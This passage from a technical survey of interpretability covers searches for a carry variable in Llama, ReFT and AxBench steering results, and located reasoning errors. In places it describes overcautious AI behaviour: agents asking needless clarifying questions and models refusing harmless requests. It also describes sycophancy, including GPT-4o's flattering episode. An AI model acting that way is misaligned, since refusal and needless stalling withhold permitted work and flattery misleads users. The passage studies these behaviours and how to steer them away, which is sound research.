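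They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others, with edits at the last token of the subject. Swapping the subject's gender then had a strong effect on the odds of a plural verb in many of Pythia's layers, and most of all in layer 4. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer changed the odds by a factor of about 17. (This doesn't mean that "are" became more likely than "is", since the score measures only the change.)

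Rotations also changed the odds, by a factor of about 8 for the best one in Qwen. In GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well, with factors of 12 to 13. Sutter and colleagues don't say whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium found the same kind of false variable, but it is hard to see what else they could have found, so using a rotation only partly protects against finding a false variable.

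Nobody would propose this rule as an explanation of Pythia, so the false variable is harmless. The carry is a bigger problem because a model could plausibly use it to add.

### From 91 to 81

For the carry, Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on 34,400 pairs of sums, tested them on 1,000 others, and made the edits at the last token of the question. Llama gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations again failed, but the richer map could change the tens digit as the high-level model predicts, most reliably in layer 20.

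To see how the edit worked, they moved test prompts to points across the plane of the map's two special coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry form two separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lie in a region where the answer stays the same. The answer changes along the other diagonal, rising by ten on one side of this region and falling by ten on the other.

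So moving a sum without a carry to where the sums with a carry lie doesn't change the model's answer. Copying both coordinates from the source makes this move, so it should have no effect. Copying only the first coordinate does change the answer, but it moves the state to a part of the plane where none of the original prompts lie. Copying part of the plane therefore has an effect that copying all of it should not, just as some swaps had more effect than patching the whole state.

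The result is different for genuine number agreement. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on sentences in which "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". In Pythia's layer 2, the swap changed the odds by a factor of about 74. Singular subjects lay in the region where an edit favours singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the plural region, so moving a prompt from one group to the other does change the verb. This is what we would expect if the model uses the variable, but one genuine case is a weak basis for a general test.

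They also trained the map to add or subtract amounts other than ten. If the amount is 3, copying a carry into 18 + 11 should change the answer from 29 to 32, and copying the absence of a carry into 27 + 64 should change it from 91 to 88. The map produced the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth three. I find this their most convincing result because it shows that the search would have succeeded whether or not the model had a real carry variable at layer 20. Success with ten is therefore very weak evidence that the model has one.

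Testing on new inputs doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make entertainment count as positive and food as negative, regardless of the adjectives. When they tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, a swap between food and entertainment still multiplied the odds of the intended word over the other by about 37. Tests with new names had shown that the map for the untrained Pythia model relied on memorised answers. This map doesn't need to memorise anything, because Llama already represents the topic and the sentiment of sentences it has never seen. Even swaps between two sentences on the same topic changed the odds by a factor of about 4 on average.

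### Removing the variable

If a model relies on a variable, removing it should make the model less accurate. Sutter and colleagues deleted the part of Llama's state that lies in the learned plane at layer 20 and let the model finish its run. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials that deleted random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. Deleting the learned plane did slightly more damage than deleting a random one, but the drop was tiny. If the digits are random, 45% of sums have a carry, so a model that lost the carry completely would get roughly half its answers wrong.

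A removal test can show a large effect when a model relies on what is removed. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same Llama model adds. They found that 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, perform most of the computation. The table compares the two studies, which used different sets of sums.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
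|---|---|---|
| The learned carry plane, layer 20 | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Random planes, layer 20 | 99.1% | 99.12% |
| The 28 addition neurons, layer 18 | 95% | 24% |
| All other neurons in the MLP of layer 18 | 95% | 86% |

Using DAS, Feucht and colleagues also found that information about the two numbers reaches the last token before the MLP of layer 18, and that a swap just after this MLP can transfer the finished sum with an IIA of 100%. The edit at layer 20 therefore comes too late to change a carry before it enters the sum, and more likely changes the sum itself.

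The timing also limits the removal test, because deleting a carry after the model has added the numbers is weak evidence of whether it used one while adding them. The test shows that the model doesn't need this plane from layer 20 onwards. That is enough to reject the proposed explanation there, but not to rule out a carry elsewhere in the model.

Llama may not need a carry. The 28 neurons respond to the sum periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group of neurons represents the sum as a position on a circle. On the circle with period 100, 27 is 27 hundredths of a turn, and adding another 64 hundredths gives 91 without carrying a one to the next column. This could explain why rotations revealed so little, although Feucht and colleagues didn't look for a carry. They shifted the model's answers towards a chosen number by setting the positions on these circles to those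 of that number, but they had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal.

Other evidence suggests that some models do handle carries outside the parts that compute single digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes swaps in those parts of a model. When a swap gave the sum a new units digit that should have come with a carry, the tens digit generally did not change to match.

Sutter and colleagues point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a removed part, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane. The researchers deleted only 2 of 4,096 dimensions, so the same information may also survive in other directions.

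*Refit the Probe* (2026) proposes a way to address the second weakness. The researcher trains a probe to predict the variable, removes the direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Then the researcher deletes all the collected directions from the running model and compares the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same size. In nine of the ten cases tested, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces. In one task, erasing 23 directions made the variable unreadable without harming the model's performance, so the model evidently didn't depend on the variable in that form. Nobody seems to have done this for the carry in Llama. Doing it before layer 18 would be a much better test of whether the model uses a carry than deleting one plane at layer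 20.

### Control without the explanation

The edit at layer 20 controls Llama's answers on new sums, but the carry contributes very little to that control. If moving the state along b raises the answer by ten, someone who wants a higher answer can push it that way directly, since the source input only determines the direction of the push. Deleting the variable would not stop the model from carrying, because the model would still add correctly without it.

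The search therefore found a usable steering direction, but the description attached to it was wrong. Sutter and colleagues don't report what else the edit changes. They also don't conclude that Llama has no carry variable, since one could exist in a non-linear form. They favour more flexible maps when rotations fail, provided that researchers check whether the map has joined two unrelated directions.

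### A search that found no carry

Even a large subspace doesn't guarantee success. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for the carry in Olmo 3 7B as it worked through four-digit sums in writing. It compared an early version of the model, trained on example answers, with the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

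Dalton used Boundless DAS, the version that also learns the subspace's size. Each pair of sums differed in the carry into the tens or hundreds column, and Dalton chose them so that a successful swap would change one digit of the answer and leave all the others alone. The search used 1,024 pairs for training and 256 for choosing among layers, positions and training runs. On 64 new pairs, the results were as follows:

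| Measure | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the subspace, out of 4,096 dimensions | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Swaps that gave exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Swaps that left all the other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The method edited about half of the state and still gave the predicted answer for only 1 pair in the early version and 8 in the final one. It also scored only 3.1% and 9.4% on the pairs used to choose the edit, so poor generalization to new sums doesn't fully explain the failure.

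Two other methods also failed. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the state along a probe's direction favoured the predicted answer no more than pushing it along random directions did. Copying the whole layer-27 states of the eight tokens before the relevant step never produced the complete predicted answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which used probes to read carries from a Llama 3 model, had warned that its results don't prove that the model follows a carrying procedure.

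These failures don't show that Olmo has no carry. Dalton notes that the carry might be spread over several tokens and layers or stored non-linearly, or that the search may have covered the wrong places. The study also differs from the work on Llama in its model, the length of the sums and the number of training pairs, and it didn't use the richer linear map. That map might have succeeded, but after the results with amounts from 1 to 9, its success alone would be little reason to believe that Olmo has a carry.

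Olmo may also keep part of the carry in its written working, where it can read the value later. When Dalton blocked the final version's attention to both the statement that produced a carry and the one that used it, the relevant digit changed more often than when two random statements were blocked. Other digits changed too, so the effect can't be due to the carry alone.

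## Steering towards chosen concepts: the same kind of edit without a verified explanation

Someone who only wants to control a model's answers, as with the edit to Llama's sums, could leave out the high-level variable and train the edit directly. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) does this with representation fine-tuning, which changes one term in the formula for distributed alignment search (DAS).

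### From copying a value to learning one

Let R now stand for only those rows of the rotation that define the chosen subspace. A DAS swap is then

h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b),

where R h_s is the subspace's value on the source input. LoReFT, the main version of the new method, uses

h_new = h + Rᵀ(W h + c − R h).

The edit uses a learned matrix W and a learned list of numbers c to compute the value to write from the model's current state, instead of taking that value from a source input. The training data are prompts with the responses the researcher wants, and the loss is −log p for each word of those responses, where p is the probability the edited model gives that word. No high-level model predicts what an edit should do. The network's weights stay frozen, and the researcher chooses which layers and prompt tokens to edit by trying several options on separate data.

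Two earlier edits are special cases of this formula. With a single direction and W = 0, it becomes h + (c − r · h) r, the edit that Minder and colleagues used to choose between context and memory. With W = R, the terms in h cancel, and the edit adds the same vector, Rᵀc, to every state. W can read from any direction in the state, while R determines where the edit writes. That freedom also allowed Sutter and colleagues to build a false carry variable, but it is less of a problem here because nobody claims that the subspace holds a particular variable. *ReFT* suggests that the method may be powerful because it creates new causal pathways or changes the strength of existing ones.

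The 2024 results compared LoReFT with other methods that adapt a model by training few parameters, mainly LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. The percentages in brackets are the number of trained parameters relative to the model's size.

| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, accuracy | LLaMA 7B | 74.7% (0.826%) | 80.2% (0.031%) |
| Commonsense questions, accuracy | Llama 3 8B | 80.8% (0.700%) | 86.6% (0.026%) |
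| Arithmetic word problems, accuracy | LLaMA 7B | 46.9% (0.826%) | 42.6% (0.031%) |
| Following instructions, win rate against an older OpenAI model | Llama 2 7B | 81.5% (0.1245%) | 85.6% (0.0039%) |
| Language understanding, average score | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 (0.225%) | 88.2 (0.014%) |

On LLaMA 7B, LoReFT trained about 2 million parameters and LoRA over 50 million. LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning. The researchers suspect that an edit to the prompt has less influence as the response gets longer.

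### Five hundred concepts

Those tasks have right answers or a standard measure of quality, but people often want to steer something more open-ended, such as how much a model writes about a given subject. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *AxBench*. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from published labels for sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, language models wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

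The benchmark tests detection and steering separately. For detection, each method scores new texts for the presence of the concept. Some of these texts are deliberately confusing because they use a related word in another sense. A method is measured by the probability that it scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while the edit is active. Another language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

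score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that never touches on the bridge gets nothing. Half of the instructions serve to choose the strength of the edit for each concept, and the other half provide the result.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
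| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, which puts a written request for the concept before the instruction, did best overall. Its lead came from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77. At layer 10 of the smaller model, LoReFT scored 0.701 and prompting scored 0.698.

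ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. During training, the size of the edit depends on how strongly the text already activates the direction, which ties steering to detection. When used for steering, ReFT-r1 adds a multiple of the direction, as the difference of means does, but its steering score was more than twice as high.

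The linear probe is the clearest case of a description without control. Its direction was among the best at detecting a concept, but among the worst at making the model produce it. Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Using the training examples to choose sparse autoencoder features raised their detection score to 0.917 but left their steering score at 0.157.

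With every method that adds a vector, the model followed its instructions less well as the strength increased. The benchmark therefore measures one kind of side effect, but it doesn't test whether the model keeps its other knowledge and abilities.

### Later results on the benchmark

The low score for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches among features that seemed likely to affect the output and chose a steering strength for each. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA had on the benchmark, but not as well as prompting. The comparison somewhat favours these features, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which a promising feature existed, whereas the original test fixed its concepts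 in advance.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, steer models by changing individual neurons in attention heads across many layers. They first choose the neurons with the largest predicted effect on the wanted answer. Then they repeatedly revise which neurons to change and by how much, because the effect of changing one neuron depends on what happens to the others. For twelve simple tasks, such as translating an English word into French, changing between 1 and 64 neurons was usually enough to make a model perform the task without examples. On AxBench, the method needed more neurons to match recent steering methods.

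Ernst and colleagues describe two other successors to ReFT-r1. RePS trains an edit on preferences between responses, and HyperSteer uses a second network to compute a steering vector for each situation. These advances came from better labels, training objectives and searches, and none required verifying an algorithm inside the model.

### Using swaps to decide where to steer

A swap can still be useful for choosing a place to edit. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, applied this idea to behaviours that show only over a long answer, such as writing in verse. Their method works as follows:

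1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question, and record the model's answer to each.
2. Run the prose prompt, but replace the output of one attention head with its output on the verse prompt.
3. Score the head by log p(verse answer) − log p(prose answer), using the probabilities of the complete answers.
4. Repeat this for every head, and steer those with the highest average scores.

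Step 2 is an interchange intervention. The high-level model has a single variable that determines which of the two answers the model gives. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one of several abstractions that might fit.

They also tried two scores that take less compute. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every swap from gradients, and knockouts set a head's output to zero instead of swapping it. As baselines, they used heads whose states a linear probe could use to predict the behaviour, and heads chosen at random. Besides verse, the target behaviours were refusing harmless requests and criticising a haiku that the user claims to love.

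The researchers steered the chosen heads in Qwen 14B, OLMo 13B and SOLAR 10.7B in three ways. They added the difference between the heads' average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, overwrote the outputs with the average for the wanted behaviour, or trained a ReFT edit. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table averages their success rates over the nine combinations of model and behaviour. Each rate is an average over ten steering strengths and twelve numbers of heads.

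| Way of steering | Heads chosen by swaps | By attribution patching | By knockouts | By probes | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% | 51% | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| Overwriting with the mean | 39% | 38% | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| ReFT | 31% | 32% | 21% | 29% | 24% |

Choosing heads by swaps helped most with the difference of means. There, at least one of the three causal scores significantly beat a baseline in 94% of comparisons. For overwriting the figure was 78%, and for ReFT it was 44%. Apparently a trained edit can often find a way to produce the behaviour from whichever heads it is given. (ReFT's low averages don't make it the weakest method at its best settings. It mostly worked best at low strengths, while the difference of means needed high ones.)

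With the best settings for each combination, adding the difference of means to fewer than 10% of the heads succeeded at least 94% of the time, except for refusals in SOLAR, where it succeeded 64% of the time. But the researchers chose these settings on the same 50 prompts they had used to find the heads and build the vectors. On other datasets, the success rate was 40% to 80% for refusals, 20% to 80% for verse, and 10% to 30% for criticism.

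The criticism task also shows why the description of an edit matters. In the contrasting prompt, the user hates the haiku, so a model that flatters its users will find faults in it. The steering vector probably makes the model respond as though the user had expressed the opposite opinion, which makes its answers more critical without making it less inclined to agree with people. This may be one reason the edit transferred poorly to a test in which experts state their views.

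Localization was also unnecessary in many cases. Steering a randomly chosen 3% of the heads made every answer to the original prompts critical. Adding the vectors to all heads at normal strength often worked about as well as steering a selected few more strongly, although it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant.

Scores that selected the fewest heads tended to lead to the largest losses on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while gently steering all heads did little damage. This is probably because a few heads must be steered more strongly to produce the same behaviour. *Steering at the Source* (2026), however, reports that steering only three heads that govern style and persona kept the text more coherent than steering the residual stream. So editing fewer parts of a model doesn't guarantee fewer side effects, and researchers have to measure them in each case.

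### Did the explanation help?

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) counts better steering among the practical gains from causal abstraction. Christopher Potts, who co-authored DAS, ReFT and AxBench, is replying to people who think interpretability only analyses models and never improves them. He thinks anyone who answers that such improvements fall outside interpretability has defined the field too narrowly.

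This is a fair account of where ReFT came from. The researchers got the formula from DAS, which also gave them a reason to expect that small subspaces would be good places to edit.

A sceptic can answer that the useful part was the edit and that nobody needed the verified explanation. One of the tests in *ReFT* supports this. A simpler version, DiReFT, uses

h_new = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + c),

with no rotation and no subtraction of the old value. It is essentially LoRA applied to the model's states. On the commonsense questions it scored only 0.9 to 1.2 points below LoReFT and still beat LoRA on all four models. Most of the advantage over LoRA therefore didn't depend on the particular form of edit that came from DAS.

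Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. Research on explanations led to a good method of control, but ReFT provides no evidence that a verified explanation of a given model makes that model easier to control. In Generative Causal Mediation, which comes closer to testing this, causal information about the model helped considerably when the steering vector was a simple average, and much less when the researchers trained the edit for its purpose. PSI's requests for a named answer also worked best after training for that purpose.

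Potts is more cautious about safety. He cites the episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internal mechanisms played a part. In August 2025 he still had no example of interpretability succeeding in safety, though he thought interpretability would become important once behavioural tests began to fail.

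### Why successful steering doesn't identify a variable

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when a vector makes a model more polite, the experiment shows that the vector is a control handle, meaning that the output changes with the strength of the edit. It doesn't show that the model itself computes its answers through a politeness variable along that direction. The vector may combine several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

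*Causal Abstraction* draws the same distinction. A passed interchange test implies some control, as Geiger and colleagues explain, but control doesn't imply that a test would be passed. (Some errors that researchers have located in a model's reasoning also resist steering.)

The non-uniqueness is easy to see in the addition network that stored u and v, where only u affected the output. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the state changes the output by the same amount. More generally, let J be the matrix that records how each output responds to each coordinate of the state. To first order, adding v changes the outputs by Jv, and if Jn = 0, then

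J(v + n) = Jv.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects, and reports the same problem across several models, traits and ways of finding the vector. This affects control as well as explanation. Because J depends on the prompt, two vectors that seem interchangeable on the tested prompts may behave differently on others.

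A vector can also control something simpler than its name suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests vectors built from multiple-choice questions. A vector that favours a certain judgement should still favour it when that judgement moves from option A to option B. On NormBank, a dataset about social norms, the vectors' effect depended more on the option's original position than on its meaning, under all five rearrangements. An improved score on the original questions would not have revealed this. Tests with open-ended answers sometimes led to different conclusions from the multiple-choice scores.

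Joshi and colleagues describe what would support the stronger claim. The vector should work on new kinds of input and affect little else, and changes to it should combine correctly with the rest of the model's computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets up a test of the last requirement. A model reads a series of moves and reports the current state after each one. If an edit changes the state the model is working from, the model should apply the next move to the new state, not merely report it once. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) adds the test that the carry in Llama failed, measuring the effect of adding a direction separately from the effect of removing it.

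Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. They note that this may reflect loose terminology rather than unreliable results, because words such as "encodes" have no agreed causal meaning.

Someone who only wants a polite chatbot may not care whether politeness is a variable in the model. Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying a subspace for the concept, without separating its individual dimensions, may be enough for that purpose, whereas editing a single fact requires more precision. But the user still needs to know when the edit will stop working. A verified variable would give some reason to expect the edit to work on new inputs. Without one, the only evidence comes from the inputs on which someone has already tried it.

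## Steps in reasoning that were located, and whether they could be corrected

A step in a calculation has a single right result, unlike steering towards a concept, so researchers can check whether an edit corrects the step. Finding where a model takes the step may not be enough to correct it. For edited facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that, after accounting for the layer edited, knowing where the model seemed to store a fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

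Three studies from 2026 locate steps in reasoning and then try to change them. Intervening at one place is a weaker test than matching a full algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show that intervening at one place corresponds to a chain of three variables, in which the input affects the located part and that part affects the output. The chain does not specify what the middle variable represents or what rule sets its value.

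### A running product in one or two directions

In the state-tracking task of *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the model multiplies a series of moves one at a time, so the right continuation is known after any edit. In one version, the running product is 1, i, j, k or the negative of one of these, and order matters because i·j = k but j·i = −k. The letter depends only on which moves have occurred, but the sign also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. A second version uses the symmetries of a square, which also give eight values but follow a different multiplication rule.

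The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the product after every move. They then edited its internal state in layer 12, at the token where it had just written the sign:

h_new = h + Π(μ_new − μ_old).

Here μ_old is the average state for the current product, μ_new is the average for the same letter with the opposite sign, and Π projects the difference onto a chosen subspace. The edit leaves the written token unchanged. If the product is −k and the next move is i, the model should write j, but it should write −j if the edit has changed the product to k.

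The next sign followed the edited product on 80% of test items in the first version and 91% in the second, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same size. The researchers used 16 directions out of 3,584, but one was enough for the first version and two for the second.

After an edit, the model's answers usually changed with the next move as they should, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a particular sign. For example, if the edited product is k, the move i should produce a minus and the move j a plus. The researchers also copied in a state from another run that had actually reached the edited product, choosing runs that continued with a different sign. The model applied its own next move on 80% and 90% of items in the two versions, and otherwise gave the other run's next sign.

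The edit only worked in models that had learned to write the intermediate products. Models trained on final answers alone stayed near chance under the edit, even though a probe could decode the sign perfectly at the edited token. The probe's accuracy is unsurprising, since the token is the sign. The contrast was the same in Mistral-7B, where the edit worked on 93% and 94% of items after the full training.

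The edit could also affect the rest of the calculation. When Qwen generated its own working, the final answer followed the edited product in 72% of cases in the first version and 85% in the second. These figures include only runs in which the working was right up to the edit, which were 46% of runs in the first version and 77% in the second.

For the first version, the researchers traced the effect to attention in layer 22. Blocking one connection between the edited token and the next sign removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited product over the original. With the same connection blocked and no edit, the model apparently still got about 80% of the next signs right, so it may have another way to work out the sign when there is no edit.

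This study comes closest of the three to a tested causal abstraction. Its high-level model has an explicit rule, new product = move × old product, and the researchers varied both the old product and the move. The 80% and 90% figures with copied states are in effect interchange intervention accuracies (IIA). But the edits changed only the sign, not the letter, and the researchers had trained the model to write down the variable they then edited.

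The edits replaced right intermediate results with wrong ones, so they didn't correct any mistakes. The same method could presumably repair a wrong sign, but anyone who knew the right sign could rewrite the token instead.

### Whether steering uses the same place

The researchers also tried Function Vectors, a steering method that averages the outputs of a few influential attention heads and adds the result to the model's state. In the first version of the task, the method produced the intended next sign in 64% of new cases. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the edit's squared length lay in the subspace that carries the sign, so they conclude that steering doesn't write directly to that subspace.

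Their figures make this less certain than it sounds. The steering edit was 2.19 times as long as the subspace edit, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.254. Steering therefore moved the state about 0.56 times as far in the direction of the subspace edit as the subspace edit itself did (0.254 × 2.19 ≈ 0.56). That movement could account for a good part of steering's effect, and repeating the steering without that component would show whether it does.

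The case is clearer for two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors had to make up for shuffled examples in the prompt. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the normal difference between the model's states with correct and shuffled examples. At the normal length, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the states from the prompt with correct examples at every later layer. In the past-tense task, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one.

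Copying the correct state at just one layer also had almost no effect. Successful steering therefore didn't work by recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer. The researchers tested only one task and one layer in each model, and the information might be at other tokens, which they left unchanged.

### The layers that write a wrong minus sign

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied real mistakes, collecting about 1,500 sign errors from five models in determinants and integration by parts. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B calculates a 4 × 4 determinant, which is a sum of four terms with alternating signs. It writes a minus before the third term instead of a plus, does everything else correctly, and answers 323 instead of 83.

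To find where the wrong sign arises, they replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. They then applied the logit lens, which converts the model's state at each layer into scores for the next word as if that layer were the last. Among errors where the written sign had a clear lead over the other sign, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. They also measured how much each layer's MLP contributed to the lead and picked out two or three layers per model, such as 77 and 79 in Llama, whose layers are numbered 0 to 79. Correct solutions relied on the same layers.

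To change the sign, they used the weights with which the model scores its output words. Let d be the weights for "−" minus the weights for "+", adjusted for the model's final normalisation and scaled to length 1. The edit to a layer's output is

h_new = h − α(h · d)d.

Setting α = 1 removes the component along d, and setting α = 3 reverses it and doubles its size. The table shows how often the edit changed a minus to a plus when applied to two layers with α = 3.

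| Model | Determinants: wrong solutions | Determinants: correct solutions | Integrals: wrong solutions | Integrals: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |

A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs, so the effect is specific to this direction. But on determinants, the edit changed a larger share of the minus signs in correct solutions than in wrong ones for every model except Phi. Even in Llama's wrong determinant solutions, 9 of the 42 changes made a correct sign wrong. Llama solves about 81% of these determinants without help, so leaving the edit on would do far more damage than good. The edit looks promising only on Qwen's integrals, where it changed 13 of 35 signs in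 wrong solutions and none of 50 in correct ones.

This result is likely given how the researchers built the direction. Subtracting it favours a plus over a minus, whether or not plus is correct. Layer 79 is Llama's last, so an edit there is close to changing the output scores directly.

The researchers also copied the average state from correct solutions into wrong ones at Llama's layer 79, which changed 27 of 189 signs. But many of the correct solutions had a plus at that point, and when the researchers used only those with the same written sign, the number fell to 8. These layers again seem to carry the choice of sign but little information about whether it is a mistake.

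Agarwal and colleagues argue that the mistake doesn't come from earlier layers, because the logit lens would have revealed it there. That doesn't follow, because the logit lens reads only directions that correspond to output words, and a model could use some other direction to record which term it has reached.

This evidence is the weakest of the three as a causal abstraction because the only variable is the sign that the model is about to write, much like the trivial explanation of addition whose only variable is the final sum. A proper test would use the rule for determinants, in which a term's sign depends on its position. Researchers could copy the position from one term to the next and check that the sign changes.

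### Why the wrong signs resisted

Agarwal and colleagues give four reasons why finding the layers did not make the errors correctable:

- Several layers write the same sign, so the others can make up for a missing one.
- Some models have layers that oppose the habitual minus, and steering doesn't touch these.
- Some layers push towards a minus whatever the model is about to write, while others amplify whichever sign is ahead, and the amplifying layers are harder to counteract.
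- The direction has more influence on wrong answers than on correct ones.

Redundancy is the best-supported explanation, especially in Phi, where about fifteen late layers contribute to the sign in determinants. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with their averages lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34 logits, from a median of 17.8. A lead of 17.8 makes the minus about 54 million times as likely as the plus. The strongest standard edit left about 58% of the lead, so the minus was still about 30,000 times as likely. Editing a single layer at four times the usual strength changed 12 of 57 determinant errors.

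The size of the lead is therefore probably a better guide to how easily a model can be steered than the location. Mistral had the smallest leads and was among the easiest models to change. Phi was the hardest to change, even though it had one of the clearest locations, with 97% of its determinant errors and all its integration errors peaking late. The researchers had predicted this from an earlier batch of errors before they scored the new one. Of their 29 scored predictions, 23 held.

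The results don't fit the claim about amplifying layers. Llama has the clearest amplifier and Qwen the clearest fixed push towards a minus, but steering changed more of Llama's errors on both tasks. The idea that wrong answers are influenced more is also hard to reconcile with the determinant results, where correct solutions were generally more vulnerable.

### Questions that an agent didn't need to ask

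*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies models acting as simple office agents. A user asks the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one such draft exists. In a matching test, the same request is ambiguous and the agent should ask. A set of rules labelled the needless questions in place of a human supervisor, and two human annotators agreed closely with the labels.

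Only five of the thirteen model families considered were suitable. The other eight almost always asked questions, almost never asked them, or didn't follow the required format. Four of the five suitable families asked needless questions in 84% to 90% of clear cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the state at the last token of the prompt, whether the model would ask a question. They then changed the state's value along the probe's direction. Setting this value to the average for cases where the model acted removed only 12% to 20% of needless questions in four model families, and 75% in Phi-4. Moving it past that average by the full gap between the asking and acting groups removed 72% to 100%. Changing the state along random directions removed at most one question, but the researchers tested this only at the milder setting, where it barely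 moves the state. The control therefore can't rule out that a large change in any direction would work.

After the stronger edit, Qwen2.5-3B acted on the right item 95% of the time. The edit supplied only the decision to act, so the model itself must have selected the item.

A second probe detected whether the request was ambiguous. In four families, its reading was similar whether the model asked or acted. In the two of these where the researchers edited along the probe's direction, at most one needless question disappeared, so training these models to recognise ambiguity would probably not help. In Phi-4, needless questions were more common when the probe's reading was closer to ambiguous, so better recognition might help there.

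*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in medical triage. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of 144 hazardous cases, although a probe of its states ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The best steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 it had detected. Patching corrected 6 and made it miss another 6. The probe's score may overstate how well the model's states represent hazard, because physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were messages from real patients. A probe that recognised only the source would score 83%.

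### Steering, local training and broad training

Zavattari and colleagues compared three ways to reduce needless questions, along with a plain instruction not to ask them. Steering acted only when one probe indicated a clear request and the other predicted a question. The two training methods used LoRA on the same corrected examples, one changing only the layers around the located place and the other changing all layers. Success meant reducing the burden on a simulated overseer who watches some of the episodes:

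burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) ÷ all episodes.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B come from three runs of each method.

| Method | Parameters trained | Reduction in burden | Change in justified questions, out of about 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
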